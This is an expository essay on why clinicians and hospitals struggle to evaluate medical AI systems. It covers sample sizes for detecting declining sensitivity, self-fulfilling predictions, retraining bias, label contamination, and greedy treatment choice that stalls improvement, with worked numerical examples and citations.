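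Breast screening has a partial remedy. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) describes the usual practice of checking suspicious mammograms by examining tissue and normal ones by two years of follow-up. But many researchers skip the follow-up. Of the 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to integrate AI into screening, only seven linked women with normal results to a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers that screening had detected.

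Selective testing can also distort what a system learns. Physicians often order more tests for a patient with an unremarkable heart tracing when something else about the patient worries them, so the patients who get tested are sicker than their tracings suggest. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* shows that tracings with no sign of disease can be associated with higher risk among tested patients but not among untested patients.

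Timely feedback does seem to help when physicians get it. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* describes an experiment in which 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. They were randomly assigned to receive no feedback, to learn whether each answer was right, or to also learn why the correct diagnosis was correct. They then diagnosed ten more X-rays without feedback. The fit between their confidence and accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.05 without feedback, 0.12 with simple feedback and 0.19 with explanations.

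Despite these gains, even the best group's confidence remained a poor guide to whether an answer was right. The interns were also learning about their own accuracy, which is easier to give feedback on than the accuracy of a system whose answers they have adopted. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* notes that researchers have linked overconfidence to fewer requests for diagnostic tests. A physician who is too sure of an answer, whether her own or the machine's, may therefore not order the test that would show it is wrong.

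### How experience can strengthen a false belief

More experience doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people are so confident in judgements that studies have found to be poor. They modelled someone who makes a judgement, acts on it and uses the outcome to decide whether the judgement was good. Under a wide range of conditions, that person could learn to be overconfident and stay that way.

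*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) summarises why it is hard to learn from outcomes whether a judgement was good. People usually can't observe what would have happened after a negative judgement. For example, an employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. Similarly, a physician may not learn that a patient was wrongly cleared if nobody tests her again. Successes also depend on things other than good judgement, such as how common the outcome is, how many people are selected, and whether the action itself changes the outcome, as treatment often does.

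Few people who are screened have the disease, so most of those a system clears are healthy even if it misses many cases. With 80% sensitivity, the invented system misses 10 cancers, and 855 of the 865 people it clears (98.8%) are healthy. If its sensitivity fell to 50%, it would miss 25 cancers, but 855 of the 880 people it cleared (97.2%) would be healthy. A physician who judged the system by her cleared patients' outcomes would still find it right almost every time.

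A physician could know all this and still be unable to learn much. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and serves them better. The better service brings better tips, which seem to prove him right. To test his judgment, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, and he might lose money by doing so. To test a diagnostic system the same way, a physician would have to ignore some of its warnings and investigate some of the patients it had cleared. If she ignored a warning, a patient could die. Investigating cleared patients is much safer, but it means extra tests for people who are nearly all healthy.

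### How many patients one physician would need

Even a physician who learns every patient's true diagnosis, groups the cases correctly and has no bias towards the system still has to distinguish a real decline in its performance from chance.

If a system's sensitivity for a disease falls from 90% to 80%, it misses twice as many patients with that disease. A physician who sees ten such patients a year should then expect two misses instead of one. But a system with 90% sensitivity will miss two or more of the ten in about 26% of years, and one with 80% sensitivity will miss one or none in about 38%. She can therefore learn very little from a single year about whether the sensitivity has fallen.

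A standard calculation gives the number she needs. She has to decide how often she is willing to raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, say 5% of the time, and how likely she wants to be to notice a real fall, say 80%. For a test that looks only for a decline, these choices correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842 on the normal curve. The required number of patients with the disease is then:

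n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

At ten patients with the disease a year, that takes almost seven years. Monti and colleagues explain that the total number of patients needed is the number with the disease divided by its prevalence, so if 1% of her patients have it, she has to see about 6,900. *Requirements for Minimum Sample Size for Sensitivity and Specificity Analysis* (Bujang and Adnan, 2016) gives a corresponding figure of 107 patients with the disease for distinguishing 80% from 90%. This figure is higher because the calculation starts from 80%, where results vary more by chance, and is consistent with a test for change in either direction.

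Ten cancer cases a year is realistic for a family doctor only if all types of cancer are counted together. *Time Intervals in the Pathway to Diagnosis of Patients with Cancer* reports that British general practitioners diagnose about one cancer a month. *How health system factors affect primary care practitioners' decisions to refer patients* gives an older estimate of 7.5 a year, based on diagnoses in 2008. If a system looks for only one type of cancer, a family doctor might not see 69 cases in a whole career.

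Specialists see more cases, but often still too few to judge performance by outcomes. In *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014) calculated that it takes 2,770 mammograms to show that a radiologist who finds 4.4 cancers per 1,000, the American median, is performing better than 2.4 per 1,000, the threshold for the lowest tenth. The average American radiologist read 1,777 a year. It took only 120 mammograms to show that the same radiologist was not recalling too many women for further tests, because recalls are much more common than cancers. A physician who keeps count would likewise notice a surge in an AI system's false alarms long before she could establish that it was missing more tumours.

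The same researchers followed four radiologists for three years. In seven of the twelve yearly results, the numbers were too small to show whether the radiologist was detecting enough cancers. Two radiologists fell below the threshold in one year, but all four performed adequately over the three years combined. Burnside and colleagues add that results combined over a long period may not reflect current skill. The same is true of a machine if its developer updates it before the physician has enough cases. Pooling cases across hospitals would be quicker, but a physician can't do that with only her own patients.

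The seven-year figure also depends on her hearing about every miss. Out of 100 patients with the disease, a system with 80% sensitivity will flag 80 and miss 20. If she hears about only half of the misses, the system will seem to have caught 80 of 90, or 89%. If the developer promised 90%, she will conclude that the system is working as advertised, and seeing more patients will make her more certain.

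Large failures are easier to detect. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, about eight patients with the disease would be enough to meet the same standard, so she could notice within a year. She could also notice an error that affects one kind of patient. If the system missed everyone with the disease who also had asthma, two such misses in a row would be strong evidence, because a system with 90% sensitivity for these patients would miss both only 1% of the time. But if one in ten of her patients with the disease had asthma, she would need about two years to see two of them, and she would have to suspect asthma in advance. If she looked for a shared feature only after the misses, she would find one even if the system had no systematic error, because any two patients have something in common.

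## What happens to the evidence once the system shapes diagnosis and treatment?

Once a system is in use, hospital records describe patients whose physicians saw its output and acted on it. If that changed the patients' treatment, it may also have changed their outcomes. Pooling records could supply the thousands of cases that one physician lacks, but it won't correct for this effect, because the added patients' physicians also acted on the system's output.

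Researchers call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the predicted outcome. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two hospital examples. A warning that a patient will probably return to hospital can prompt follow-up care that prevents the return. A forecast that a patient will die can lead physicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Afterwards the first prediction looks wrong and the second looks right, whether or not either was a good prediction.

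### Two risks for the same patient

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two risks for a patient with characteristics x, such as age and blood pressure. The first, f(x), is the probability of the event under usual care, with no score in use. The second, g(x), is the probability when physicians use the score to guide their decisions. A score should estimate f, because physicians want to know what will happen if they do nothing extra. Records from before deployment show f, but once every patient gets a score, new records show only g.

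One example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Physicians can prescribe aspirin to women with high scores to lower their risk. If a developer later refitted the score to these women's records, the new score would underestimate the risk for similar women in future.

Suppose 1,000 patients a year each have a 40% risk of some event under usual care. A preventive treatment halves the risk, and physicians give it to anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The developer retrains the model each year on the latest records.

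| Year | Predicted risk | Treatment | Events among 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score | – | Nobody | 400 |
| Original score | 40% | Everybody | 200 |
| After retraining | 20% | Nobody | 400 |
| After retraining again | 40% | Everybody | 200 |

The original score was exactly right about f, and using it prevented 200 events, but it predicted twice as many events as the records show. Retraining appears to fix this because the new score of 20% matches the records perfectly. Once physicians use the new score, however, all the patients fall below the treatment threshold and the 200 events return.

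Keeping the old records in the training data would only delay the mistake. With 1,000 old patients at 40% and 2,000 new ones at 20%, the average is 27%, which is again below the threshold. Leaving out treated patients wouldn't work either, because physicians treated everybody at this level of risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a group of patients who get no score, so that some new records still show f.

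A model could instead estimate each patient's risk with and without treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, favour this approach where feasible, but it ideally needs data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, it depends on strong assumptions about why some patients got the treatment and others did not.

### Success that looks like failure

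Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more a model and the resulting treatment improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They add that refitting may not always be the best response. Their argument applies when physicians act on the predictions and the action works, as hospitals intend.

Treatment can also make the system seem worse at ranking patients by risk. If the example also includes 1,000 untreated patients with a 10% risk, the score has a 70% chance before deployment of ranking a patient who has the event above one who does not, counting ties as half. After deployment, treatment lowers the high-risk group's event rate to 20%, closer to the other group's 10%, and that chance falls to 60%. The intensive care model that Kopanitsa followed showed a similar decline in ranking after deployment,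 and its calibration also declined. Those figures alone can't show whether the model was getting worse or staff were preventing some of the transfers it predicted.

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyzed what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a system. In their mathematical model, each new score uses only the latest round of patients, higher scores bring stronger intervention, and nothing else changes between rounds. They assume that each score fits its data perfectly, so any errors come from the retraining. They prove that the predictions either settle at a value that accounts for their own effect or end up alternating between two values.

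Which of these happens depends on how sharply physicians respond to the score. The invented example swings because a small change in the score can switch treatment on or off for everybody. The theorem assumes that intervention changes smoothly with the score, so it doesn't cover such a hard threshold, but a steep enough smooth response has the same effect.

The score settles if physicians respond to it less sharply. Suppose they treat all 1,000 patients when the score is 40%, half of them when it is 20%, and proportionate numbers in between. Successive scores are then 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and so on, settling at about 27%. Physicians then treat two-thirds of the patients, and about 267 have the event, as the score predicts. The score is now perfectly calibrated, but 67 more patients a year have the event than under the original score, which seemed to be wrong by a factor of two.

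Liley and colleagues also show with a counterexample that a better method of fitting the model can produce worse measured performance once interventions are in place. A hospital could therefore reject a real improvement because the new version scored worse on the hospital's own records.

### Failure that looks like success

Suppose a system predicts death for 100 patients in intensive care, of whom 70 would die even with full treatment and 30 would survive. If physicians trust the system and give all 100 only comfort care, and all of them die, the records will show 100 correct predictions and no evidence that the system was wrong about 30 patients.

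The opposite mistake remains visible in the records. If the system predicts that a patient will survive, and the patient dies despite treatment, the prediction was clearly wrong. A hospital that reviewed its unexpected deaths would find these cases but none of the 30.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which retraining makes the error worse. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient does not receive ECMO and dies, as do similar patients. After retraining, the model puts the chance of survival at 0%. If ECMO improved in the meantime, nobody would learn that it could now save such patients.

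A prediction can prevent physicians from learning from an outcome even when it doesn't change that outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a philosophical analysis, includes cases in which the prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. In one example, physicians withdraw treatment from 100 patients, 70 of whom would have died anyway. The physicians cannot tell those 70 from the 30 they might have saved.

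An accurate model can also harm patients and look better as a result, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

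In an invented example, the centre has 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours and 1,000 with fast-growing ones. When it treated everybody, 70% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survived six months. Without radiotherapy, 70% and 20% would survive. The new policy therefore causes 200 more deaths within six months. It also widens the survival gap between the groups, so the chance that the model ranks a survivor above someone who died rises from 65% to 75%.

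Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a deliberately simple setting. Physicians previously treated either everybody or nobody, the model adds one yes-or-no characteristic that they had ignored, and a threshold then decides who gets treatment. The mix of patients stays the same. Under those conditions, a change in ranking can mean either harm or benefit, depending on the old policy and on whom the model selects for treatment:

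| Old policy | New policy | If ranking improves | If ranking worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everybody | Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Treat patients with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everybody | Treat patients with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |

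Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues produced harmful models with improved ranking even when treatment effects were not extreme. But in real hospitals, physicians usually treated some patients and not others before the model was introduced, and the researchers leave that more complicated case to future work.

Calibration is more informative. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. In the preventive treatment example, patients did better than predicted. A physician who knew that nothing else had changed could tell harm from benefit by the direction of the gap. But sicker patients or a new drug could produce the same gaps. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note that researchers agree much less on which measures to monitor in these conditions than on how to validate a model initially.

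### What retraining does to a model that causes deaths

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used records of about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital to simulate the repeated retraining that worried Froomkin and colleagues. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the simulated clinician believed it, the researchers changed the patient's recorded outcome to death. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the cycle.

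About 10% of the patients died, and the model initially predicted death for 20% of those who survived. Among 1,000 new patients, the simulation would therefore record 180 survivors as dead, more than the 100 patients who actually died. When clinicians always believed the model, its false alarm rate kept rising over successive updates. In one test, its ability to rank patients stayed stable, so a hospital that tracked only ranking would have missed the change.

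The simulation also shows the risk of leaving a model alone. Over two decades of records, a model retrained every year on correct outcomes did much better than one that was never updated, which in turn did better than one retrained on the altered outcomes. Retraining on only the most recent year, which helps a model adapt when a hospital changes its practice, was among the worst methods because it discarded the older, correct records.

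In the simulation, sceptical clinicians slowed the decline. Some followed the model only part of the time, and others trusted it less as its false alarm rate rose. The second approach helped with one type of model but not with another. It also required information that real physicians would lack, because the clinicians' trust depended on the model's errors on the original, unaltered records. The new records would have made the model look better than it was.

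In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), the same team found that complex models deteriorated more than simple ones when the initial false alarm rate was high, because the complex models could fit the false outcomes more closely. They also point out that silent running, in which a hospital records a system's output without showing it to clinicians, can't reveal this problem, because predictions that nobody sees can't change what happens.

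The main results of both studies assume a worst case, in which clinicians always follow the model and every patient who wrongly receives palliative care dies. In the 2022 study, the model deteriorated less when false predictions were less likely to come true.

### When the system's answer becomes the diagnosis

A death is a real event even if the system helped to cause it, but a diagnosis in a patient's record may just be the system's own answer, which a physician accepted and entered. If researchers later use that record as the reference standard, they are partly comparing the system with itself. This problem, called label contamination, can happen even if the patient's health doesn't change.

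Suppose that physicians in the invented screening programme accept every answer the system gives, and that no biopsy or blood test can confirm or rule out the disease. The records will then list all 135 people the system flagged as having the disease and all 865 it cleared as not having it. The system's sensitivity and specificity will both appear to be 100%, when they are actually 80% and 90%.

Physicians would correct some of the errors. In the dermatology experiment, they reached the right answer about a third of the time when the language model was wrong. If they corrected a third of the errors here and left the system's correct answers alone, they would remove 32 of the 95 false alarms and find 3 of the 10 missed patients. Measured against the resulting records, the system would have a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%. A system will look more accurate if physicians defer to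 it more readily.

A model retrained on these records would learn to repeat the 63 false alarms and 7 misses that nobody corrected. Adam and colleagues observe that once a model is part of the decision, nobody can separate human error from machine error using the recorded labels. Medicine had a version of this problem before AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how studies of diagnosed cases shape physicians' understanding of a disease, which then affects whom they diagnose. If some kinds of cases are more likely to be diagnosed correctly than others, the errors can perpetuate themselves.

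### Where the effect is weak

The system's answer can't change whether a tumour is already there. If every patient in an evaluation has a biopsy, and the pathologist doesn't rely on the system, the result is a fair test of the diagnosis however much the system influenced the physician. Balcarcel and colleagues compare predictions that don't affect the outcome to weather forecasts. The biopsied patients must include those whom the system cleared. A biopsy shows only what the patient had on that day. Survival depends on treatment, which the system may have influenced.

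The effect is also weak if physicians' decisions don't change or the treatment doesn't work. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if, for each kind of patient, one of these conditions holds. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That seems too strong, because the model could help physicians stop a treatment that doesn't improve survival and so spare patients its side effects. But a hospital that cites steady calibration as proof that its system is saving lives is probably misinterpreting it.

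Evidence from one working system suggests that the effect can be modest. CHARTwatch, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced in 2020, warns staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) examined 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. The researchers then simulated retraining under different assumptions about how often an alert prevents the outcome, of which 10% was closest to what they had observed. They estimate that contamination would change the model's ranking measure by less than 2% at any one retraining, though the changes would add up over time.

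A low figure for one system doesn't rule out effects from other systems in the same hospital. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes simulations with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. In one scenario, a hospital introduces a model that predicts kidney injury and later builds another that predicts death. If the first model helps physicians protect patients' kidneys, some patients may survive because of it, and the hospital will train the second model on records that the first has already changed.

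### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

A hospital with good records from before deployment can compare the share of deaths that the model predicted before and after physicians began to use it, as Adam and colleagues suggest. If this share rises significantly and the model hasn't changed, its predictions may be causing some of the deaths. The test needs no experiment, but a change in the patients could also raise the share.

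*Actions Have Consequences* (2026), by Gower-Winter and Krempl, describes a more direct method, which is to assign each person one of two predictions at random, such as "high risk" or "low risk", and compare the two groups' outcomes. Random assignment matters because a real model predicts high risk for sicker patients, who would do worse in any case. If the randomly assigned groups' outcomes still differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions must have affected them.

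The paper also gives a formula for the number of people required. If a share a of one group and a share b of the other have the event, and the test uses the usual 5% significance level, the number in each group is:

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

For the event rates of 40% and 20% in the preventive treatment example, this gives about 41 patients in each group. That is a minimum, because a typical result would only just reach significance, so about half of such tests would miss the effect. The conventional 80% chance of detecting it requires about 82 in each group. If the predictions only lowered the rate from 20% to 18%, the minimum would be almost 3,000 in each group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of people available.

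The test also requires a yes-or-no outcome, correct records, and enough time for the outcomes to appear. The simple comparison assumes that predictions affect everybody in much the same way. If a "high risk" label led to treatment that helped some patients and harmed as many others, the averages could match, so a negative result doesn't prove that predictions have no effect.

So far, the evidence for the method comes from outside the clinic. Gower-Winter and Krempl added artificial effects to existing datasets, two of them medical, and also used data from a fashion website that had placed recommended items on the page at random. Placement affected clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect was so small that the method detected it only about half the time, even with samples of 100,000.

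In a hospital, random predictions would mean telling physicians that some very sick patients were at low risk. Gower-Winter and Krempl recognise that such testing may be unethical. A hospital could instead randomise which physicians see the real score. It could then compare g with f directly, but some patients would be left without the system.

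## Why is stalled improvement harder to see than error?

Most errors eventually leave a trace. A cancer that a system misses makes the patient ill, and a hospital that links its records well can count such patients. Stalled improvement is harder to count because it is a difference between two numbers, and a hospital usually has only one of them:

gap = attainable performance − current performance

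A hospital can measure a system's current performance on its own patients. Attainable performance is what the best available method would have achieved on those same patients. If nobody used that method on them, their records contain no result from it.

Even if a cancer registry tells the hospital about every tumour the system missed, a physician reading the files can't tell which ones a better method would have found, and may reasonably conclude that all of them were too small to detect.

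Comparing a system with its own past does little to reveal stalled improvement. The three hypothetical systems below all started five years ago with a sensitivity of 80%, the best attainable at the time.

| | Sensitivity now | Attainable now | Gap | Change over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 75% | 80% | 5 points | A decline |
| Stalled improvement | 80% | 90% | 10 points | None |
| Slow improvement | 83% | 95% | 12 points | A rise |

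The system with the best-looking chart has the largest gap. A hospital can work out a minimum and maximum for this gap. If another method finds 87% of cancers in similar patients and the hospital's system finds 80%, the gap is at least seven points and at most 20, because no method can find more than 100%. Without results from another method, the minimum is zero, so the hospital can't rule out that its system is already as good as possible.

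### When nobody is left to label new images

Froomkin and colleagues describe two ways in which improvement might stop. In the first, machines make the diagnosis, physicians still choose the treatment, and someone then invents a higher-resolution scanner. A radiologist who could recognise tumours on the old images would have little trouble with the sharper ones, and might notice things that nobody could see before. A machine-learning system would need a large new set of images labelled with correct diagnoses, but the specialists who could supply those diagnoses would by then have left the field or never entered it.

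The same shortage would arise if a hospital wanted to find smaller tumours, or if researchers changed their understanding of a disease and somebody had to regrade the old images. Developers also need correct diagnoses to show that a new version is at least as good as the one it replaces. Physicians acquire the skill of labelling by treating patients, and Froomkin and colleagues compare it to what economists call a positive externality, a benefit to others that nobody pays for. A hospital that replaces its radiologists saves their salaries, but the lack of labels harms future patients everywhere.

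Developers could use patients' outcomes instead of expert labels, but that takes a lot of work and possibly years. They could also have the old system label images for the new one. For skin cancer, someone would photograph the same mole with the old camera and the new one, and attach the old system's diagnosis to the sharper picture. For CT scans, many patients would have to accept a second dose of radiation. The labels would also repeat the old system's errors, so if it can't detect a small tumour, the sharp image of that tumour would be labelled healthy.

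A new scanner probably doesn't always require a new system. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, on CT scans from 23 scanner models. Its performance was broadly consistent across the four manufacturers. If a new scanner produces sharper images, an engineer could also reduce them to the old resolution and keep using the old system. The system would work as well as before, so nobody would see an error, but patients would gain nothing from the better scanner.

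Developers may also need fewer labels than they did in 2019, because training first on unlabelled images has since become common. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledged that smaller training sets would take less of physicians' time, but they doubted that learning from unlabelled images would be enough, because some labelled cases must still define what the machine should look for.

Testing a system can require few labelled cases. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that Moscow's health authorities gave a commercial breast-screening system, using 100 mammograms that two expert radiologists had labelled with access to biopsy results. Only 50 of these showed signs of disease, so a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the test could reveal a large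 gap in sensitivity but not a small one. A lack of labels would therefore stop all progress only if specialists became very scarce and their skills faded.

### When the system never tries the alternative

In the second scenario the system also chooses the treatment. If it always recommends a particular course of drugs for one type of cancer, no new data will show how well radiation works. Froomkin and colleagues add that clinicians can change their goals, for example by giving more weight to a side effect that troubles their patients. A machine-learning system continues to optimise the measure its developers chose.

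Froomkin and colleagues reject the argument of Juan Mateos-Garcia, an innovation researcher, that "entropic forces" will inevitably degrade an algorithm's accuracy. They still worry that improvement may stop, because the system may reinforce its early decisions when another path would be better.

A small example shows how that can happen without any visible error. Suppose treatment A helps 60% of patients and treatment B helps 70%, but nobody knows this. A hospital has long experience with A and tries B on ten patients. On average seven of them will recover, but the chance that five or fewer recover is about 15%:

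P(5 or fewer) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 5, ≈ 0.15

After such a result, B appears to help at most half of patients. A system that picks the treatment with the better record will give A to every later patient. It will correctly predict that 60% of them recover, and retraining on each year's results will confirm the prediction. If the hospital has 1,000 such patients a year, 100 more would have recovered each year on B, but there is no wrong prediction for anyone to investigate.

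The opposite mistake, choosing a worse treatment after a lucky start, corrects itself. If B helped only 50% of patients, seven or more of the first ten would still recover about 17% of the time. The system would then choose B, but B's observed recovery rate would fall towards 50% as more patients received it, and the system would go back to A. This correction requires new data, which the system doesn't get when it drops a good treatment after an unlucky start. Over time, the mistakes that remain are mostly about treatments the system has stopped using.

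Mathematicians study this as a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round, a gambler chooses one machine, or arm, and sees only what that machine pays. A "greedy" gambler always chooses the arm with the best record so far. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) repeats a classic example in which the gambler tries each arm once. If the best arm happens to pay nothing and another arm pays out, the greedy gambler never tries the best arm again.

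The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example in which the greedy rule gets stuck like this a quarter of the time, and its losses keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. It advises against using only a few samples to rule out an option that might be the best. In the medical example, if the hospital had tried B on 100 patients instead of ten, the chance of observing a recovery rate below 60% would have been about 1%.

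A gambler who gives future winnings less weight than present ones can fail to find the better arm, even with perfect planning. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, traces proofs of this to work by Rothschild in 1974. If all winnings count equally, a standard strategy leads to complete learning. Physicians are closer to the first case, because their main duty is to the patient in front of them, not to patients who will fall ill in ten years.

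Physicians without AI can have the same problem. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) points out that when people act in turn, learn from one another's results and always choose what looks best, together they behave like a single greedy algorithm.

Greedy choice sometimes works well. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds that it can beat a standard exploring algorithm when there are many arms and too few rounds to explore them all. Medicine more often has a few treatments and many future patients, which favours exploration. A more relevant exception is that results for one option sometimes carry information about others, as *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* notes. A system that gives B to older patients and A to younger ones also keeps collecting data on both. Improvement is most likely to stall when there is a treatment that the system recommends to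 nobody.

In principle, the hospital could solve this by giving some patients the other treatment at random. If 50 of the 1,000 patients a year received B, the hospital would need about 142 of them, or almost three years, to have an 80% chance of detecting that B was better. If B actually helped only 50%, this would mean five fewer recoveries a year, compared with the 100 a year that the hospital loses by never discovering a better treatment. But physicians would be giving those 50 patients a treatment that appears worse. Froomkin and colleagues contrast medicine with the board game Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved by playing against itself and could lose any number of games without hurting anyone.

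This problem affects diagnosis less than treatment. The textbook explains that the greedy rule would be sound if every round revealed the reward each option would have given. A biopsy comes close to this because it shows whether "cancer" or "no cancer" was the right answer, whichever one the system gave. A developer can then run a new program on the stored images and score it against the same biopsies, without putting any patient at risk.

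A hospital can't test a better method on its old records if nobody tested the patients whom the system cleared, or if the method needs a measurement that the hospital never took. A new program can reread an old scan, but nobody can run a new blood test on patients whose blood the hospital didn't keep. So the closed loop that Froomkin and colleagues fear is a serious obstacle to finding better treatments, but less of an obstacle to improving diagnoses that hospitals can check independently.

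### How long a gap can last

Evidence from outside the loop can expose a gap. Medicine's own history suggests that it does so eventually, but sometimes very late.

A medical reversal occurs when a rigorous study finds that an accepted practice is no better than what it replaced, or is worse. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* cites a count by Prasad and Cifu, who looked at one year of *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that made claims about medical practice and found that about 13% were reversals. This is a share of published articles, so it doesn't mean that 13% of medical practice is wrong.

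One reversal concerned stable angina, chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion. Cardiologists began opening narrowed coronary arteries with balloons in 1977, and later added stents to hold them open. In 2007 the randomised trial COURAGE found that adding the procedure to good drug treatment did not reduce deaths or heart attacks, and a later trial, ISCHEMIA, supported that result. In the 30 years before COURAGE, cardiologists could see on a screen that the artery was open again, and most of their patients would have lived for years either way. They needed a comparison group on drugs alone to learn that the procedure wasn't the reason those patients survived.

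A system would also have to take in the new evidence. According to Sensible Medicine, many AI tools that answer clinical questions first retrieve the articles whose wording and meaning best match the question. Just after COURAGE, such a tool would have found more papers in favour of stents than against them. This argument applies to a standard design, but developers can give more weight to recent and better studies. A diagnostic model that does not retrieve articles will not change until its developer updates it.

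Differences between hospitals can reveal a gap without a formal trial. Suppose ten hospitals each try treatment B on ten of their own patients and reject it if five or fewer recover. The chance that all ten reject B is less than one in a hundred million, so at least one will almost certainly keep using it. If all ten instead buy one program whose developer tried B on a single group of ten patients, the chance that every hospital rejects B rises to 15%. Froomkin and colleagues use the term "diagnostic monoculture" for medicine's reliance on one mechanised approach to diagnosis in a specialty.

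Even a large difference between two hospitals can be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing recovery rates of 60% and 70%, an analyst would need roughly 350 patients from each hospital, even if the patients were otherwise alike. In practice, one hospital may treat sicker people, which makes the comparison harder.

Rival products could also provide a comparison, but US regulation doesn't require makers to find out which is best. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to a product already on sale. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 126 of the 155 AI devices cleared this way in 2024 each relied on a single earlier device. If the earlier product was well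 below what was attainable, a new one could be equally far below and still show equivalence.

### Whether devices improve after clearance

A maker that wants to change a device already on sale generally has to send the Food and Drug Administration a new submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Since 2022, the law has let the maker instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan lists future changes and how the maker will test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission.

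FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, lists changes that may qualify, including retraining the model on new data from the same kind of patients, adapting it to other makes and models of scanner, and adding an input such as age. The device must keep its intended use. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* cautions that a plan is "not permission for unrestricted autonomous learning after deployment". But these plans address part of the first scenario, because a maker with enough labelled images can prepare for new scanners.

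Makers' plans for modifying their devices do much less to reveal stalled improvement than to reveal error. FDA recommends testing each modified version against the original device and the last modified version, both of which are earlier versions of the same system. Its examples of triggers for retraining are the arrival of a certain amount of new data and a drift in the data, not the discovery of a better method elsewhere. A maker also doesn't breach its plan if it never carries out the planned improvements.

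*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had such a plan. The researchers think this may be a missed opportunity to improve performance, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The count doesn't show how often makers update their devices, because a maker can file a new submission without a plan, or have a plan and make no changes.

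Fibresolve is one of the few devices with published results for an update made under a plan. Its first version used only the CT scan, and the second also used the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The maker tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The second version found three more cases and gave three fewer false alarms, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant.

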